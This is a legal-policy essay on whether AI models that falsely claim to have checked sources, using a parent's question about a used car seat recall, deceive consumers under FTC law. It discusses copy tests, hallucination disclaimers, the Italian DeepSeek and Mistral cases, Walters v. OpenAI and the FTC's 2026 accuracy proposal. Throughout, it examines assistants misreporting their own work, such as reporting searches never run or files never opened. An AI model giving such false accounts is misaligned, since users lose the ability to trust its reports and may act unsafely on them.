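A company could cite the findings of Yazan and colleagues in its defense, arguing that if some people always check answers and others never do, a false claim that the assistant checked changes nobody's behavior. But the participants were answering trivia questions for £0.10 each, which gave them little reason to change their habits. Even a parent who never verifies answers might treat the seat differently after reading "I have not looked this up". The interviewee who said that a confident answer removed the need to check was describing the kind of change in conduct that makes a claim material.

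Where the presumption doesn't apply, the policy statement accepts evidence that a product with the claimed feature costs more than a comparable one without it. A developer that charges extra for a plan with more web research would itself supply such evidence. The FTC also accepts consumer testimony and reliable surveys. In *Verification Without Distrust*, 77 people described what would make them confident enough not to double-check, and they most often asked for sources. Variant C appears to include one. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that AI text affects purchases, but it doesn't isolate the influence of a claimed check.

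### A copy test for the car seat answers

A copy test could measure what people infer from variants B and C. Suppose researchers recruit 1,200 adults who have used an assistant in the past month and who own or expect to get a used car seat. They show each person one screenshot with the parent's question and an answer, assigning 300 people at random to each version:

| Group | Answer |
|---|---|
| Variant B | "It has not been recalled." |
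| Control for B | "It has not been recalled, as far as I know from my training. I have not looked this up." |
| Variant C | "It has not been recalled," followed by a link in the position of a footnote |
| Control for C | The control answer for B, followed by the same link labeled "You can check here" |

The controls show how many people would report a lookup even after reading that there was none, because they skimmed the answer, guessed or assumed that assistants always search. A company would probably object that the blunt denial gives participants the right answer and makes the difference look larger. Researchers could respond by adding a group that reads only "As far as I know, it has not been recalled." This group would test how much the confident wording adds to people's belief that a lookup took place, while the blunt control tests whether disclosing the missing lookup would correct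 that belief.

The order of the questions matters, because asking about a lookup could put the idea in people's heads. The researchers would ask:

1. "What does this answer tell you?" (in the participant's own words)
2. "What would you do next with the seat?" (use it, check for a recall first, stop using it, or not sure)
3. "Before answering, did the assistant look up this seat's recall status, answer without looking it up, or can you not tell?"
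4. "What makes you say that?"

Anyone in the variant B or C group who says the assistant looked up the seat is wrong, because the activity log has no record of a lookup or of the page being opened. The net share misled is the percentage of the test group who give that answer minus the percentage of the control group who do.

Suppose 120 of the 300 people who see variant B say that the assistant looked up the seat, compared with 45 of the 300 in its control group. The net share is 40% − 15% = 25 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60/300 + 0.15 × 0.85/300), or 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 18 to 32 points. If variant C's numbers were 195 and 60, the net share would be 65% − 20% = 45 points, with an interval of about 38 to 52. These figures are invented to show the method.

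The second question provides evidence of materiality. If 105 people in the variant B group and 60 in the control group say they would use the seat without checking for a recall, disclosing the missing lookup would have changed the stated plans of 15% of readers.

The FTC has no fixed percentage for a significant minority. The two surveys in *ECM BioFilms* found a net difference of at least 31 points and a raw share of 23%, and the Sixth Circuit had let earlier findings stand at 10% or 15%. Under those precedents, the invented result for variant B would probably be enough, since its whole range is above 15%. With a net share of 5%, the enforcer would have to argue mainly from the five words of the answer, none of which mentions a search.

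## Whether a warning about mistakes cures a false claim of checking

Many assistants display a standing notice near the text box that they can make mistakes, and a company accused of deception would point to it. The FTC judges a presentation as a whole, so it would have to consider the notice. If people who saw the notice understood that "I checked the recall database" might describe a search that never happened, the company would have a defense. But the usual wording covers errors in general, and US law sets a high standard for what a disclosure must correct.

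### What a disclosure must achieve

Sellers may qualify a claim with further information, as when a car dealer advertises a low monthly payment and adds the length of the lease. The FTC requires such a disclosure to be *clear and conspicuous*. *.com Disclosures*, the agency's 2013 guide to online advertising, tells sellers to put the disclosure as close as possible to the claim, make it prominent and use language their audience understands. Its 2023 endorsement guides define a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that is difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand, and add that an online disclosure should be unavoidable. A clause in terms of service that the parent accepted months before asking about the car seat would fail this standard because of its placement alone.

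A disclosure that people notice can still fail if it doesn't correct the false impression. The leading case is *Removatron International Corp. v. FTC* (1989), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Removatron sold a machine that applied radio-frequency energy to hairs through tweezers, and claimed without adequate proof that it removed hair permanently. Some of its advertising contained qualifications, but the court held that a qualification must be "sufficiently prominent and unambiguous to change the apparent meaning of the claims" and must leave an accurate impression. The court said anything less would probably just confuse people by creating "contradictory double meanings".

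The First Circuit applied the same test in *FTC v. Direct Marketing Concepts* (2010), a case about infomercials that promoted dietary supplements as remedies for cancer and other diseases. The sellers pointed to disclaimers in the programs, but the court found them inadequate.

Even an accurate disclosure about the exact claim in dispute may not cure the deception. In 1987 Kraft added a footnote to its cheese advertisements explaining that a slice had 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk, but still lost its case. The company in *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006) mailed small checks to businesses and individuals, with fine print on the back stating that anyone who cashed one agreed to pay for internet service. The Ninth Circuit found the mailing deceptive despite the truthful fine print, and noted that fewer than 1% of the 225,000 customers billed had ever logged on.

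Under the FTC's 2013 guide, a disclosure can also limit a claim that would otherwise mislead, but it cannot cure a false one. If the disclosure contradicts the claim, the seller has to change the claim. An assistant that tested only a program's login page could properly write "I ran the tests for the login page", because "for the login page" limits the claim to what it tested. A notice that the assistant may not have run any tests would contradict its claim to have run them, and the company should remove that claim instead of adding the notice.

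### "Can make mistakes" beneath "I checked"

Suppose the parent reads variant A, "I checked the recall database. This seat has not been recalled", above a line saying that the assistant can make mistakes. The line is close to the answer and always visible, but people may stop noticing it because it appears under every answer.

The greater difficulty is that the warning is compatible with the claim of checking. A pharmacist who checks a prescription can still get it wrong. A sensible parent who read the warning, understood it and took it seriously would still conclude that the assistant had searched the database but might have misread the result, when no search took place.

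The false claim can also make the notice less effective. Standing notices commonly include a request to check the answer, and "I checked" means that the assistant has already done so. The answer also names the database, which gives the parent another reason not to check.

Even if a company cannot warn users about every way in which a language model can fail, it can prevent the assistant from claiming checks that the activity log does not show, or correct the answer before the parent sees it. Either measure would be easier to defend than a warning that the assistant's reports about its own work may be untrue.

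The notice could help the company more with variant B, "It has not been recalled", because the answer doesn't mention a lookup and the net impression depends on what surrounds it. The copy test described earlier could measure this by showing another 300 people variant B with the notice underneath. In the invented results, 40% of people inferred a lookup from the bare answer, and 15% did so even after reading that there had been none. The company would have a strong defense if the notice reduced the 40% to 17%, but a drop to only 38% would mean the notice had almost no effect.

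In variant D, the parent needs to know that the database was out of date or that the search might have failed because of a mistyped model number. A date beside the result would show the database's age, which a general warning about mistakes would not do. The parent might also reasonably think the warning referred to the assistant's wording rather than to the data.

### The Italian cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI

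Italy's competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, has examined such notices in detail. In 2025 it opened cases against the Chinese developer DeepSeek; the French developer Mistral, which makes the assistant Le Chat; and the Turkish company ScaleUp, whose Nova AI app gives access to several other companies' models. It alleged that all three told users too little about hallucinations.

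The authority cited Articles 20, 21 and 22 of the Italian Consumer Code against DeepSeek and Mistral. These articles contain Italy's version of the European rules on professional diligence, misleading actions and misleading omissions.

AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, reproduces the allegations in the DeepSeek case, which began on April 2, 2025. The only warning in DeepSeek's chat window was allegedly "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The home, registration and login pages had no warning. DeepSeek's terms of use acknowledged that answers might contain errors, but they were in English, and the link to them was at the bottom of the home page.

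The authority considered the missing information relevant both to the user's choice of DeepSeek over a competitor, which it called a "commercial decision" under the Consumer Code, and to what the user then did in the mistaken belief that the answers were fully reliable. On that reasoning, a false claim to have searched for recalls could matter both to the parent's choice of assistant and to what the parent does with the car seat.

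DeepSeek replied that no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that its existing notices were enough. It still offered changes in September 2025 and revised them in November. AGCM (2025) accepted them on December 16 and gave the company 90 days to carry them out.

The Mistral case opened on June 3, 2025, and concerned Le Chat as it appeared on April 10. According to Mistral AI's commitments filing, the *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, the authority had found no specific warning in the chat windows or on the pages that led to them. Mistral argued that it had not actively offered Le Chat in Italy until May 29, and that everyone knew AI systems could hallucinate. It also pointed to a help center page and to terms of service that popped up on first use. Mistral proposed commitments in July and expanded them in October, and AGCM (2026) accepted them on February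 17, 2026.

ScaleUp was also accused of describing the models available through Nova AI confusingly. It argued in its *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni* that people who choose an AI system can now be assumed to know about its errors, and that Nova AI's users were more knowledgeable than the average ChatGPT user because the product was more sophisticated. ScaleUp had put a warning on its website on October 1, 2025, two days after the authority published notice of the case. It later agreed to translate the warning into Italian and extend it to the app.

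The companies agreed to display these notices, translated here from Italian:

| Service | Wording | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated content. Always verify the accuracy of answers, which may contain inaccuracies." | Below the box where users type; similar text on the registration page |
| DeepSeek, on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance | "This answer is AI-generated. Check its accuracy." | At the end of the answer |
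| Le Chat, website | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more." | Immediately below the chat bar |
| Le Chat, app | "Possible errors in answers. Learn more." | Immediately below the chat bar |
| Nova AI | "AI answers may be inaccurate. Be sure to verify that the information is correct." | Below the chat box on the website and above it in the app; also on the registration page |

The permanent notices in the chat windows link to the terms of service, which the companies also agreed to provide in Italian. Mistral promised larger type and stronger contrast. The authority said DeepSeek's new wording was clearer than "for reference only" because it included an instruction to verify answers "always" and an explicit mention of inaccuracies.

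DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations. According to its *Formulario impegni* (2025), the company would filter unreliable material out of the data before training. In later training, it would use specially written questions and answers and a reward model (software that scores the model's attempts) that penalizes hallucinations. Once the model was in use, it would prioritize authoritative sources in real-time web searches. The authority welcomed this investment but considered the improved notices sufficient to address its original allegation.

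DeepSeek's list of targets includes "search hallucinations" and "behavioral hallucinations". Either term might cover an invented report of a search, but the commitments do not define the terms or set a target rate. The commitments also describe some measures as already in place, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek agreed to change.

The authority closed all three cases without finding an infringement, as AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) announced on April 30. Its decisions make the commitments binding, and DeepSeek and Mistral each face fines of up to €10 million for breaking them. But the authority did not rule on whether the old notices were unlawful, or on Mistral's and ScaleUp's argument that users already know about hallucinations.

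The agreed notices all concern accuracy, and none would show the parent whether the assistant had searched for a recall, although AGCM knew that users could not assume it had. AGCOM had declined to advise on the cases because it regarded the chatbots as search engines, which would put them under a different EU law. In rejecting that view, AGCM noted that DeepSeek sometimes answers from its training even when the user has switched on the search function. Its example was a request to explain Pythagoras' theorem, for which it matters little whether the chatbot searches. A parent who had switched on the search function and asked about a car seat recall would have good reason to believe that the assistant had searched.

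*Generative AI and "hallucinations"* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, concludes that warnings must reach users while they are using the system, and that a service which implies its answers are reliable may be misleading without clear and appropriate warnings. A warning about hallucinations may cure the omission alleged in Italy, because it supplies the information that was missing. But it does not correct a false statement about what the assistant did, such as "I checked the recall database" when it had not.

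### *Walters v. OpenAI* and the case for warnings

The contrary view is that someone who has received prominent, repeated warnings cannot reasonably take an assistant's answer at face value. Its best support is *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation over ChatGPT's false summary of a lawsuit. OpenAI won partly because of its warnings.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) states that Frederick Riehl, the journalist who asked for the summary, had seen a line directly below the text box warning that "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He had accepted terms of use with a similar caution, and had previously received answers from ChatGPT that he called "flat-out fictional". Before producing the summary, ChatGPT had also told him that it had no internet access and "cannot read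 or retrieve any documents".

According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as stating actual facts. The court relied on the general disclaimers, on ChatGPT's replies about its lack of internet access and its knowledge cutoff, and on Riehl's admission that he knew the output was false. It also ruled for OpenAI on two independent grounds, because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was even negligent and because he conceded that he had suffered no harm.

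AEI praised the decision for encouraging companies to warn users repeatedly and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what AI tells them. This is a serious argument for general warnings, which take little effort and may protect people from many kinds of error that a developer cannot predict.

Even so, *Walters* would be weak support for a company whose assistant falsely claimed to have searched recall records. The court asked what a reader in Riehl's position would have understood, and Riehl already had a copy of the real lawsuit. Under Section 5, the FTC would instead ask what ordinary users would understand, and most parents asking about a second-hand car seat do not have the recall records in front of them.

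*Walters* also involved a warning more directly related to the false summary than the standing notice. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not read the document, which made a summary of it obviously suspect. A notice that an assistant can make mistakes gives the parent no comparable reason to doubt that it searched a database, especially if the product does have a search tool. If ChatGPT had told Riehl that it had opened the link, OpenAI would have had to rely much more on the general disclaimer.

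Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, warns against reading much into the decision because Walters's case was so weak. Goldman points out that if disclaimers alone were enough to defeat liability, there would be little point in bringing such a suit. The court did not have to hold that they were enough, given what else Riehl knew.

A German court was less receptive to a similar defense in 2026. The Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI-generated search summaries falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams (UTS, 2026). According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can verify its answers, but the court rejected this argument. The ruling is preliminary and concerns reputation, so it does not settle how consumer law treats warnings, but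 it does show that courts disagree about how much a user's general awareness of AI errors should excuse.

### Whether warnings change what users do

Experimental support for general warnings is mixed. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues had 419 people rate the accuracy of answers that were genuine, slightly false or badly false. Some participants saw a warning about possible inaccuracies, which helped them detect the false answers without making them significantly more doubtful of the genuine ones.

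In an online study of 594 people, Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that telling participants beforehand that a chatbot might give false information did not affect their trust in it, whereas an authoritative style increased it (*Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*). This result is unfavorable for a company that relies on a standing notice, since "I checked the recall database" is an authoritative statement.

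*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested a disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people, who answered logic and estimation questions before and after seeing a model's advice. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model. A warning that makes users trust every answer less may prevent some harm, but it doesn't help a parent tell whether the assistant actually ran the search it claims to have run.

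Doubt expressed within the answer may work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. These expressions applied to the specific answer, as "I have not looked this up" does in variant E.

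These studies mainly measured trust, agreement and accuracy, and none paired a general warning with a false claim that the assistant had checked something. An enforcer or a company would need a new experiment to show what happens when users see both. If some people always verify answers and others never do, as Yazan and colleagues found, a warning may have little effect on either group.

Warnings inside answers have also become rarer, at least in medicine. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou tested successive models on medical questions and images. Medical disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to the questions from 2022 models, but in only 0.97% from 2025 models. For image interpretations, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

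The researchers counted statements such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor. They did not count the permanent general notice below a chat box, so a product could still show one under each of those answers. But a business that builds its own chatbot on one of these models has to add that notice itself. If it doesn't, the parent may see "I checked the recall database" with no warning.

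## The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on when it would treat the design of an AI system as deceptive. The agency's main concern is that a company might secretly train a model to favor an ideology over accurate answers. Footnote 46 also explains how the agency views hallucinations, and a company whose assistant falsely claimed to have searched for recalls would probably cite that footnote in its defense.

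### What the FTC proposed

The proposed policy statement stems from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the order told the FTC to address how Section 5 would override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC released its proposal on July 1 after a 2–0 vote and accepted comments until July 31. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a commentary by the law firm BCLP, calls the request for comments curious because a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. The Federal Register published the proposal at 91 Fed. Reg. 41638 and still listed it as proposed at the end of August.

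The FTC argues that AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". In its view, consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue the goals they give it, and a company deceives them if it secretly steers the system toward a different goal. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices". The company's motive would not matter, and complying with a state law would be no excuse. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency's earlier AI initiatives largely concerned claims about what a product could do, whereas this proposal concerns the purposes for which a company designs its product.

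The FTC's evidence for the promise comes mostly from marketing. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, traced one of the quotations, that OpenAI is "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable", to an article about why models hallucinate. In the next sentence, OpenAI says that hallucinations remain "stubbornly hard to fully solve". The FTC cites the disputed 90% figure as evidence that consumers rely on AI. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, found that the FTC based its claim that companies distort facts on a single news story about an employee's remarks.

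A company could avoid liability by clearly disclosing that it puts other objectives ahead of those users "requested or would otherwise expect", according to the passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Arnold & Porter add that a clause in the terms of service, or a single notice that later marketing obscures, might not be enough. This is much like the standard in *Removatron*, so the proposal would not make it easier to defend "I checked the recall database" with a line saying that the assistant can make mistakes.

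### Steering and hallucination

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, quotes the FTC as saying that hallucinations do not "in and of themselves raise issues under Section 5". The FTC attributes them to "technological and resource limitations that AI systems necessarily reflect" rather than to a design decision to pursue goals contrary to users' reasonable expectations. A company can still deceive consumers by misrepresenting how likely or frequent hallucinations are.

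This distinction depends on what caused the error, and that helps the company in an ordinary case. Nobody designed the assistant to report a search it didn't run, and the company would call the false report a hallucination.

However, the words "in and of themselves" leave the FTC room to treat an assistant's false claim that it ran a search as a misdescription of the service and not just a wrong answer. Section 5 has no general exemption for misstatements with a technical cause, and the FTC can bring an ordinary deception case without proving steering.

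It is also doubtful that AI systems "necessarily" make false reports of this kind. No developer can guarantee that a model will get every fact right, but ordinary software can compare a claimed search with the activity log. The attorneys general warned the FTC that hallucinations may eventually become "abatable outputs stemming from developers' design choices". Sethi and colleagues' status line worked so well that false reports about failed lookups are arguably abatable already, but it might not prevent an agent from claiming to have read files it never opened.

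### When the developer has measured the problem

Suppose a developer tests its assistant on 1,000 recall questions while the recall database is unavailable. In 141 answers, the assistant falsely reports a successful search. An added instruction would reduce this to nine, but the developer releases the product without it. These invented numbers are close to the rates that Sethi and colleagues measured. Under the proposal, the outcome would probably depend on why the developer left the instruction out and what it told customers:

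| The developer's conduct | Likely treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| It knew about the problem but had not found the instruction | Hallucination |
| It left the instruction out to save money or time | Disputed, because the company could call this a resource limitation |
| It left the instruction out because users preferred confident answers | Closest to steering |
| It told customers that false reports were rare | Possibly deceptive, whatever caused the false reports |

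A developer's knowledge that its model hallucinates should not by itself make a hallucination count as steering. Every developer releases models with known faults. If measuring a fault removed the protection of footnote 46, only companies that avoided testing would keep it, and developers that publish their results would be the easiest to sue.

The argument about resources depends on how expensive prevention would be. The FTC describes the implied promise as the best output that resources allow, so a company might reasonably decline to have a second model review every answer. The company would have a much harder time explaining why it left out a single instruction that had worked in its own tests, unless the instruction caused other problems, such as making the assistant report failures when its searches had succeeded.

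A developer that left the instruction out to please users would be in a weaker position. The FTC accepts that AI systems balance accuracy against brevity, clarity and other goals, and that consumers often expect this. But a parent would not expect a company to tolerate invented recall searches in return for higher satisfaction scores. Proving that the developer had this motive would require internal records. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they properly document their decisions about steering and optimization, and an investigator would want those documents.

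The developer's claims to customers about how often false reports occur are a separate matter. If it advertised that its assistant "almost never" misreports a search, the 141 false reports would be evidence against that claim, though the developer could reply that databases are seldom unavailable. Even an accurate figure can mislead out of context, as it would if an advertisement presented Anthropic's 0.20% rate for Fable 5's training episodes as a customer's chance of receiving a false report.

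Footnote 46 would not protect a company in court the way a statute or binding rule could. Sayyed points out that a policy statement cannot create binding duties and that courts now interpret Section 5 without deferring to the FTC. A final version would mainly indicate which cases the current commissioners want to bring.

### Whether the industry made the promise

The FTC's docket held 40 comments in late July. Many organizations, including the ACLU (2026) and the privacy group EPIC (2026), filed theirs later, on the last day. Commenters often supported the proposal only in part. Sayyed endorses the FTC's positions on motive and disclosure, and wants to keep and expand footnote 46. The attorneys general agree that consumers rely on what AI companies say publicly, but they urge the FTC not to adopt the statement. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy*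 (2026), from a national security think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue but argues that the FTC has overlooked a significant part of the problem.

Sayyed's main objection is that the FTC infers one promise for a whole industry from different companies' slogans, many of them puffery, without the consumer evidence that he thinks *Kraft* requires here. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, three digital rights groups, add in their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the slogans differ. xAI advertises "unfiltered answers" from Grok, while Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", so a customer could reasonably expect the two to behave differently.

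This objection is weak when an assistant says "I checked the recall database", because the claim is in the answer itself and an enforcer need not infer it from a slogan. The objection still has force when the answer says only "It has not been recalled".

Sayyed also objects that the FTC presumes the implied promise is material. An express claim of checking would normally be presumed material, but Szóka and colleagues point out that this presumption rests on the FTC's assumption that a business promotes a feature because it believes customers care about it. Nobody at the company chose to write "I checked" to this parent, so the company could argue that the assumption does not apply. The argument would probably fail for an answer about a car seat, because safety claims have their own presumption, but it could matter for an answer about a film's release date.

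Sayyed proposes limiting the FTC's theory to verifiable facts, which would still let the agency act against a report of a search that never happened. But he would also expand footnote 46 to protect "ordinary multi-objective optimization", and a developer that accepted false reports in exchange for more satisfying answers might try to use that protection. The FTC could prevent this by saying in a final statement that the protection does not cover false reports about a system's own actions.

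He also suggests that, before adopting a final policy, the FTC use its power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to provide evidence about what they represent, what consumers expect and whether steering occurs. The FTC could use the same power to obtain the random sample of everyday answers and activity logs that outside researchers have lacked.

### Objections based on free speech

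Szóka and colleagues argue that an AI system's answers are generally noncommercial speech and that the FTC has never policed such speech for accuracy. They compare AI companies to encyclopedia publishers. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised "scholarly impartiality" and freedom from prejudice, and they say the FTC could not have enforced that promise without judging the encyclopedia's contents.

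The FTC has sometimes acted against publishers over claims that were easy to disprove. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), the agency challenged the marketing of a book that offered a treatment for diabetes. A federal court in Maryland declined to decide whether the book's medical advice was sound, but it found two actionable misrepresentations in the advertising: that the treatment did not involve a change of diet, and that it had been "scientifically proven" to reverse diabetes in 28 days, when there was no evidence of any such testing.

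*Agora* therefore supports action against a false claim of testing even where the product itself is protected speech. The sentence "I checked the recall database" describes the service, as the advertisements described the book, because it is about a search the assistant supposedly made for this customer. That holds even though the sentence is in the answer, which a company would argue is more like the book than the advertisements.

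Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF go further and call the proposal an unconstitutional restraint on speech. They say developers have to choose which kinds of answers to reward when they turn a raw language model into a useful assistant, so there is no neutral version for the FTC to restore. They compare the policy to a federal agency deciding whether a newspaper had put ideology ahead of accuracy. A future commission could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines.

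This objection is strong against a general standard of accuracy but much weaker against a case about an invented search, because the activity log can show whether the search took place. The three groups accept that the FTC may pursue "specific false statements tied to concrete commercial injuries" and false claims about what a product can do. But they also say the agency may not regulate the substance of what AI systems say, so they might still object to a case based only on an answer.

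The groups also object to the disclaimers. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, the government may generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. An announcement that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy would be neither, and the groups compare it to a forced profession of belief. They look more favorably on factual disclosures, such as the standing instructions a developer gives its model. "No recall search was run for this answer" is closer to a factual disclosure because the company would report an event without having to accept the government's opinion of its product.

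### Vague standards and selective enforcement

ACT, a trade association for app developers, argues that "best output" is not a uniform standard, because the best response from a creative-writing tool differs from the best response from an assistant for children. Arnold & Porter expect companies to raise the same complaint about "accuracy", "objectivity" and "ideological objectives", none of which the FTC clearly defines. They also expect businesses that adapt another company's model to have difficulty, since they may be unable to control many of the model's features.

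A claim to have searched a particular database avoids most of this uncertainty, because one can check the log for that search regardless of who trained the model. Broader claims are vaguer. "I reviewed the documents" could mean that the assistant opened every file or that it read only the first page of each, and companies could fairly ask the FTC how much review those words require.

The activity log cannot resolve concerns about political favoritism, because an agency could apply a clear rule about invented searches and still investigate only the companies it disliked. The Cato Institute compares the proposal to the FTC's warning in February 2026 that Apple News might be deceiving users through its selection of stories. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say the FTC took no action against xAI after Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers,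 whereas the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Publishing the criteria for choosing cases, or taking a random sample from every large provider, would reduce the risk of favoritism.

### State law and bias

The FTC also contends that Section 5 impliedly overrides conflicting state laws. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC's reasoning that a law requiring an AI company to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which it says could push developers to alter outputs to avoid liability for discrimination.

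The attorneys general reply that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides a state law. They also dispute that correcting bias makes a model less accurate, since a model trained on unrepresentative data may already be wrong about some groups of people. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, by NCLC, a legal organization that represents low-income consumers, also rejects the idea that removing bias deceives anyone. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

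Sayyed thinks that, even on the FTC's own reasoning, the state law and Section 5 do not conflict. If adequate disclosure prevents deception, a company can comply with both by following the state law and telling users that it has done so. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the only case the FTC cites on this point concerned natural-gas pipelines, an industry over which Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control. Section 5 does not give the FTC comparable control over AI design.

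This dispute has little bearing on unsupported verification claims, because the FTC has identified no state law that requires an assistant to say it ran a search when it did not. A state that prosecuted these false claims under its own deceptive-practices statute would be enforcing much the same prohibition as Section 5. If a state required assistants to disclose whether they had searched, a company could comply by telling the truth, which Section 5 already requires of any claim the company makes about a search.

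## Enforcement from false inspection seals to AI products

The FTC brought cases about missing verification long before AI assistants existed. Between 2010 and 2016, it acted against companies that certified websites, sold environmental seals or advertised used-car inspections. Its AI cases mostly concern what companies said in their marketing. Nearly all of these cases, old and new, ended in settlements, in which the company usually admits nothing and no court decides whether the FTC read the law correctly. The cases are therefore better evidence of what the agency is willing to charge than of what a judge would accept.

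### Seals without the checks

ControlScan, an Atlanta company, sold seals that online shops displayed to reassure customers about privacy and security. Every seal carried the current date, and on all but one type the date appeared beside the word "verified". Shoppers could click on a seal to read what it meant. In the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010), the agency alleged that ControlScan had often done much less than four of the seals conveyed:

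| Seal | What shoppers read | What ControlScan had often done |
|---|---|---|
| Business Background Reviewed | Personal information is safe with this shop | Checked the shop's address, ownership and domain registration |
| Registered Member | The shop is working toward payment card security standards | Found a possible severe weakness in the site, then never asked whether the shop was fixing it |
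| Privacy Protected | ControlScan has reviewed the shop's privacy statement and practices | Confirmed that the shop had posted a privacy policy |
| Privacy Reviewed | ControlScan reviews the privacy policies of shops in this program | Issued the seal because the shop had failed to post a policy |

The date was also misleading, because it changed every day even though ControlScan scanned some sites only once a week and never returned to others. The FTC separately charged that the company falsely claimed to review each shop's fitness for its seal daily. One seal, "Verified Secure", was based on a real weekly scan, and the FTC objected only to its date. The problem resembles variant D of the car seat example, in which the assistant really searches but the database is out of date.

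Presumably software, rather than an employee, put the new date beside "verified" on every site each day. The FTC still treated the date as ControlScan's own statement, and pointed out that the company controlled the design, content and format of its seals. A developer has less control over the exact wording of an assistant's answer, but the case is still unhelpful to a company arguing that a claim of checking must be written by a person.

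In the settlement the FTC (2010) announced that February, ControlScan agreed not to misrepresent what it verified or how often. It also had to make the shops take down their seals. The court judgment was for $750,000, but the FTC suspended it because ControlScan could not pay. The company's founder, Richard Stanton, gave up $102,000 in a separate settlement.

The name "Tested Green" implied that certified businesses had been tested. The company advertised more than 45,000 certifications and told applicants that they had to answer questions about their environmental practices, and that those seeking the "Pro" certificate might also get a site visit. According to the FTC, no applicant had to answer the questions, and no Pro applicant had to pass a site visit. A business that paid $189.95, or $549.95 for the Pro version, received a logo and a "certification verification page" to show its customers.

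The FTC charged that Tested Green's logo conveyed an independent evaluation that had never happened. It also charged the company with giving other businesses the means to deceive shoppers. The FTC used the same doctrine against Rytr in a 2024 order that it later set aside. A third charge against Tested Green concerned endorsements from two trade associations that its owner ran.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2011) did not require Tested Green to pay anything, but it bars the company from misrepresenting "the fact that, or degree to which" it or anyone else has evaluated a product's environmental benefits. Similar wording about an AI assistant's checks would suit an order against its developer. "The fact that" would cover an assistant that reported a search it never ran, and "degree to which" would cover one that read half the files and reported a full review.

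TRUSTe certified companies' privacy practices by scanning websites, interviewing clients and reviewing their documents. Under the rules on its website, every certified company would undergo recertification each year. In its *Complaint* (2015), the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC did not state how many reviews TRUSTe had carried out in that period, so the failure rate is unknown. Under the FTC's theory, the rate did not matter, because the rules conveyed that TRUSTe recertified every company every year.

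The FTC also did not identify any website that had broken TRUSTe's privacy standards while a review was overdue. The false claim of an annual check was enough for the charge, whether or not the check would have found anything. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about Colgate's sandpaper commercials. The TRUSTe case suggests that if an AI developer promises that its assistant will search every time, it can mislead users when the assistant doesn't search, even if it usually does.

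TRUSTe agreed to stop misrepresenting its certification process and timetable, and to report in more detail on its work certifying children's websites. The FTC announced that TRUSTe would pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. According to JD Supra, a legal commentary website, the payment was *disgorgement*, the surrender of improper gains, and went to the US Treasury.

### Used cars with open recalls

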